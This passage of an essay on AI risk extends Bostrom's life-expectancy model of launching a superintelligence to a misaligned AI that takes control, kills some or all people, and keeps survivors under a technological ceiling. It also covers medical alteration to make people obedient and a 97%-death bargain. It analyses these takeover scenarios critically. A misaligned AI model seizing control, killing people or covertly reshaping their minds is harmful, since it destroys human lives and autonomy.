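Soares and Yudkowsky think all such outcomes are less likely than extinction. But in an exchange with Christiano, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them. So the optimist and the pessimists both describe a partly caring AI that intervenes in human biology, and neither expects it to preserve people carefully but let them age as before. Stagnation therefore looks less likely if the AI spares people out of concern for them, though it remains quite possible under a rule against killing, a narrow bargain or neglect.

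Medicine would also give the AI a convenient way to alter people. An AI that could rejuvenate a brain could probably also make the patient more obedient, and it would not need to guard against a patient who had lost all interest in building a rival AI. People living under a computer ban would have little chance of discovering a treatment's other effects. Anyone changed drastically enough without their consent would count as dead under Greenblatt's definition.

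Christiano thinks a kind AI could avoid this without solving any deep philosophical problem. If the beings it was trying to help disliked the help, it would try something else, as most humans would. Soares worries about changes that people accept one at a time. A woman might agree to a new heart at 80, a repaired memory at 110 and a calmer temperament at 150, and end up as someone she would have refused to become if the AI had shown her the result at the start.

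## What the ceiling would cost people alive today

People who lived a natural lifespan under a technological ceiling would lose no years of life compared with a world where nobody built a superintelligence, but they might lose centuries compared with a world where people built one that worked as intended.

Both comparisons are simplest on a *person-affecting view*, in which outcomes are judged by how they affect people who already exist. An *impersonal view* also includes everyone who might be born later, so human extinction could mean the loss of trillions of future lives rather than about eight billion present ones. The person-affecting view need not be selfish. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that some dedicated altruists hold it because they do not think it obviously altruistic to create new happy people while others are suffering.

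### Bostrom's comparison

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view to work out when people should launch a superintelligence. He compares the launch to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will soon die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

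In the simplest version of his model, people alive now have about 40 years left on average if nobody builds a superintelligence. That is the world's life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, minus its median age of a little over 30. If the superintelligence works as intended, Bostrom assumes that everyone's risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. When the yearly risk never changes, life expectancy is one divided by that risk:

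*1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years*

If *x* is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when:

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true whenever *x* is below 97.1%. With a 90% risk that everyone dies immediately, for example, people would still have 140 years left on average.

### Adding a takeover that people survive

In this calculation, a superintelligence either succeeds or kills everyone. A misaligned AI might instead kill some people and let the others live natural lives under a ceiling. Bostrom does not model that outcome, but his formula is easy to extend. Let *p* be the chance that the superintelligence is misaligned and takes control, and *s* the share of people it spares. If spared humans keep their 40 years, average life expectancy after building it is:

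*(1 − p) × 1,400 + p × s × 40*

Building it is better than never building it when this comes to more than 40, which simplifies to:

*p < 1,360 ÷ (1,400 − 40s)*

The extension also gives the value of making a superintelligence safer. Lowering *p* by one percentage point replaces a 1% chance of the misaligned outcome with a 1% chance of 1,400 years. The gain for each person is:

*(1,400 − 40s) ÷ 100 years*

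| Share of people the AI spares | Building raises life expectancy if *p* is below | Gain per person from lowering *p* by one point |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 97.1% | 14.0 years |
| Half | 98.6% | 13.8 years |
| Everyone | 100% | 13.6 years |

The middle row uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, in notes for Redwood Research, that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive.

If the AI spared everyone, people would lose no years compared with never building it. But alignment would be worth only 3% less than if the AI killed everyone, because 40 years is almost as far from 1,400 years as immediate death is. Greenblatt says he does not think the number of deaths in a takeover is very action-guiding, and on these figures he is right. Someone deciding how hard to work on alignment would choose almost the same amount of effort whether they expected a misaligned AI to kill everyone or nobody.

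The answer changes if the AI supplies finished cures. If it spared everyone and gave them all 1,400 years, alignment would gain people no extra years. Nobody knows how likely an AI would be to do this, so let *c* be the chance that it gives the survivors cures. The gain from lowering *p* by one point is then:

*[1,400 − s × (40 + 1,360c)] ÷ 100 years*

If the AI spared half of humanity and had a 50% chance of supplying cures, each percentage point would be worth 10.4 years. Alignment would still be very valuable, mainly because it would save the half who would otherwise die.

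Cures have a much larger effect on the comparison with never building a superintelligence. If the AI spared half of humanity, even a 3% chance of cures would bring average life expectancy after a takeover back to 40 years. Bostrom writes that the highest tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be "as high as 100%", since it might not kill everyone. In the extended formula, survival under a ceiling justifies that figure only if the AI spares everyone, but with a small chance of cures, sparing half is enough.

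The calculation also assumes that people would never defeat ageing without a superintelligence. One commenter criticised Bostrom for treating medical progress of this kind as a side calculation without estimating how likely it was. Suppose the chance were 10%, and that success would also bring 1,400 years:

*40 + 0.1 × 1,360 = 176 years*

Spared humans would then lose an average of 136 years if the ceiling ended this research. Even if the AI spared everyone, building it would raise life expectancy only if *p* were below 90%. A ceiling strict enough to close hospitals would do more harm, because it would also shorten the 40 years.

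### Discounting and smaller gains

Without discounting, the ceiling takes away 97% of the life that people could have had. This figure counts a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year, but many people care less about the distant future. Bostrom's middle estimate is a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year now, and a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much. If the yearly risk of death is constant, the value of a life is:

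*value = 1 ÷ (yearly risk of death + discount rate)*

People with 40 years left to live have an annual risk of death of 0.025. If future years are discounted at 3% a year, their remaining lives are worth 1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 years. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, their lives would be worth 1 ÷ 0.0307, or 32.6 years. Under the ceiling, they therefore lose 44% of the value their remaining lives could have had.

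Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to people's lives, perhaps because it fails to solve ageing. Without discounting future years, the ceiling would then take away a third of the years they would otherwise have left.

| Assumption | Life under the ceiling | Life after success | Cost of the ceiling | Building is worthwhile if the AI spares half and *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
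| No discounting | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 3% discount rate | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% | 61% |
| 3% discount rate, and life after success is twice as good | 18.2 | 65.1 | 72% | 84% |
| Success adds only 20 years, no discounting | 40 | 60 | 33% | 50% |

The percentage loss from the ceiling is also the share of alignment's value that remains if a misaligned AI would spare everyone. At a 3% discount rate, more than half of that value disappears. So the claim that survival hardly affects the value of alignment depends on caring about the distant future almost as much as the present, and on success adding centuries to people's lives.

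Several commenters called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and one said that Bostrom could as easily have picked a million. With discounting, the choice hardly matters. At a 3% discount rate, even an endless life is worth only 33.3 years, and the ceiling would take away 45% of that.

People might also value the first extra decade more than the hundredth. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. He models this by raising the number of discounted years to the power of 0.74, so that doubling them makes a life about 1.7 times as valuable. With this adjustment, the ceiling would reduce the value of a life by 35%.

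The constant risk of death is a less realistic assumption, because it makes a 20-year-old as likely to die next year as an 80-year-old. Suppose instead that a 20-year-old will live exactly 60 more years and a 75-year-old exactly 12. At a 3% discount rate, their remaining years are worth 27.8 and 10.1. Success would give either of them 32.6, so under the ceiling the 20-year-old loses 15% of that value and the 75-year-old loses 69%. The young lose less because most of what they would gain lies far in the future. Bostrom similarly concludes that old and sick people have more reason than others to want a superintelligence soon.

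Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, on which living much beyond 70 adds little to a life and the ceiling would therefore take away little that mattered. He thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

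### Whether survival is a reason to hurry

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also works out how long people should wait while safety research reduces the risk. In one scenario, the chance of misalignment is 50% now and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting makes success more likely, but in the model about one person in 40 dies each year before the launch. If a misaligned AI would kill everyone, the best wait is 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years with a 3% discount rate. The other two columns come from adding survival under a ceiling to the same equations.

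| Best wait before launch | AI spares nobody | AI spares half | AI spares everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 8.2 years | 3.6 years |

Even the certainty of being spared would justify launching only about three months earlier without discounting, but almost eight years earlier with it, because people would then lose much less to the ceiling and have less reason to wait for safety.

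If a misaligned AI would spare everyone and supply the cures, there would be no reason to wait. Yet few people would agree to hand the world to an AI with the wrong goals to get their medicine a few years sooner, so they must care about more than years of life.

### Killing many people to help a few

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk in his model to stand for the expected share of people killed. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* used this to construct a disturbing bargain, in which 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% get 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be:

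*0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years*

This is more than 40, so by the simple calculation the bargain is worthwhile. The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the bargain horrible, and that a 97% chance of killing everyone should seem no better. That chance may be worse, because the survivors of the bargain could have children and continue civilisation.

The objection applies to a takeover, since a dominant AI could kill 97 of every 100 people, cure the other three of ageing, and still leave average life expectancy higher than if nobody had built it.

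Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that he did not mean to call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing part of the population at random might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results were the same. The paper also states that its analysis does not imply any particular policy. This is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic, but it implies that an average is a poor guide to whether anyone should accept the risk. The same caution applies to the extended formula, because the survivors' extra years would not compensate the dead if an AI killed half of humanity and let the rest live.

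### What people want besides more years

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for considering only people alive today. Häggström finds this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, much of whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who could live in the far future.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. Bostrom does discuss the wish to see other people do well, but he suggests that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want to hurry for their parents' sake. This covers only concern for people who are already alive. Häggström cares about future generations, and the model leaves out that preference even though an existing person holds it.

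Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables. If someone asked them what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects that most would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He rejects as paternalistic the argument that a superintelligence should be built anyway because people misunderstand their own interests. He would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

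Häggström also complains that Bostrom can publish calculations that favour speed and then deny recommending it. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He regards it as one of several ethical views that each have some influence in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to work out what each implies.

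Other commenters made objections similar to Häggström's. One wrote that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and even want to live in a world they understand. Another said that existing people care strongly about the future of humanity, so a calculation that ignores the future does not represent their interests. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on current citizens than on future generations, and often leave those generations with large debts. This is true, but people who spend little on the future can still be unwilling to gamble with extinction.

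For someone who wants humanity to continue, a ceiling is better than extinction by much more than the 3% difference in the first table suggests. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived about 73 years each, roughly 110 trillion people would live over the next million years, and extinction would prevent all of those lives. But the ceiling could be a far greater loss than 1,360 years per person if humanity would otherwise have spread to other stars.

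Freedom is harder to include, but one could count a year under a dominant AI as only part of a year of free life. If it counted for half, a spared human's 40 years would be worth 20 free years. But if the AI supplied cures that let people live 1,400 years, and each year counted for only a tenth, that life would be worth 140 free years, more than three times as much as 40 years of freedom. Many people would refuse that exchange, so a lower value for each year probably doesn't explain their objection to losing control.

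Some forms of survival could also be worse than death. A commenter criticised Bostrom for leaving out outcomes such as inescapable servitude. The commenter was mainly worried about powerful people who controlled an AI, but a dominant AI could treat people just as badly. A longer life would then be worse, since 1,400 years of misery is 35 times as much as 40 years.

Most respondents to the December 2025 poll on AI doom did not count the loss of control as doom. One respondent did, even if the takeover was bloodless and human welfare rose rapidly, because it would damage the long-term future. A person-affecting calculation would leave out that reason.

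The poll also asked for the lowest probability of doom that would make it unacceptable to develop AI as capable as people. The median answer was 1%. The respondent who expected an AI in control to help with problems such as ageing answered 80%. Another objected to the question, comparing it to asking what percentage of the world's population one was willing to kill. Only five to seven people answered, so the median is weak evidence, but it is much closer to Häggström's guess about ordinary people than to 97%.

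### How alarming survival without control should be

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano and another participant discussed how worried people should be about a takeover they might survive. The other participant thought that "misaligned AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone" was not alarming enough, because readers might assume that in the other half of cases they would live long and happy lives under a slightly kind AI. Readers might even prefer that gamble to an indefinite halt in AI development, after which they would probably die of old age.

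Christiano replied that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of death seemed to him about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance. He thought the difference mattered very little in practice compared with whether people believed a takeover could happen at all.

In the extended model, the answer depends heavily on what people compare a takeover with. If each survivor had 40 years left to live, a takeover with a 50% chance of death would leave people an average of 20 years, and one with a 90% chance would leave them an average of four.

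| Compared with | Loss at a 50% chance of death | Loss at a 90% chance of death | First loss as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successful superintelligence (1,400 years) | 1,380 years | 1,396 years | 99% |
| Never building one (40 years) | 20 years | 36 years | 56% |

Christiano's 70% falls between the two, although it was an impression he had not calculated. If the survivors also received cures, the averages would be 700 and 140 years, and both takeovers would look better than never building a superintelligence. The other participant was worried about this reaction.

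Christiano did not think that a little kindness would necessarily produce a utopia. An AI might have other, stronger preferences about people, or spare them because of a bargain. A third participant suggested that the disagreement came from two pictures of survival. If the alternative to extinction is bare survival, a 50% risk is enough to demand action, but if it is a utopia, it matters a great deal whether the odds of extinction are 1 to 1 or 20 to 1. For people who judge a takeover by their own remaining years, what the AI does about ageing could therefore matter more than whether the risk of death is 50% or 90%.
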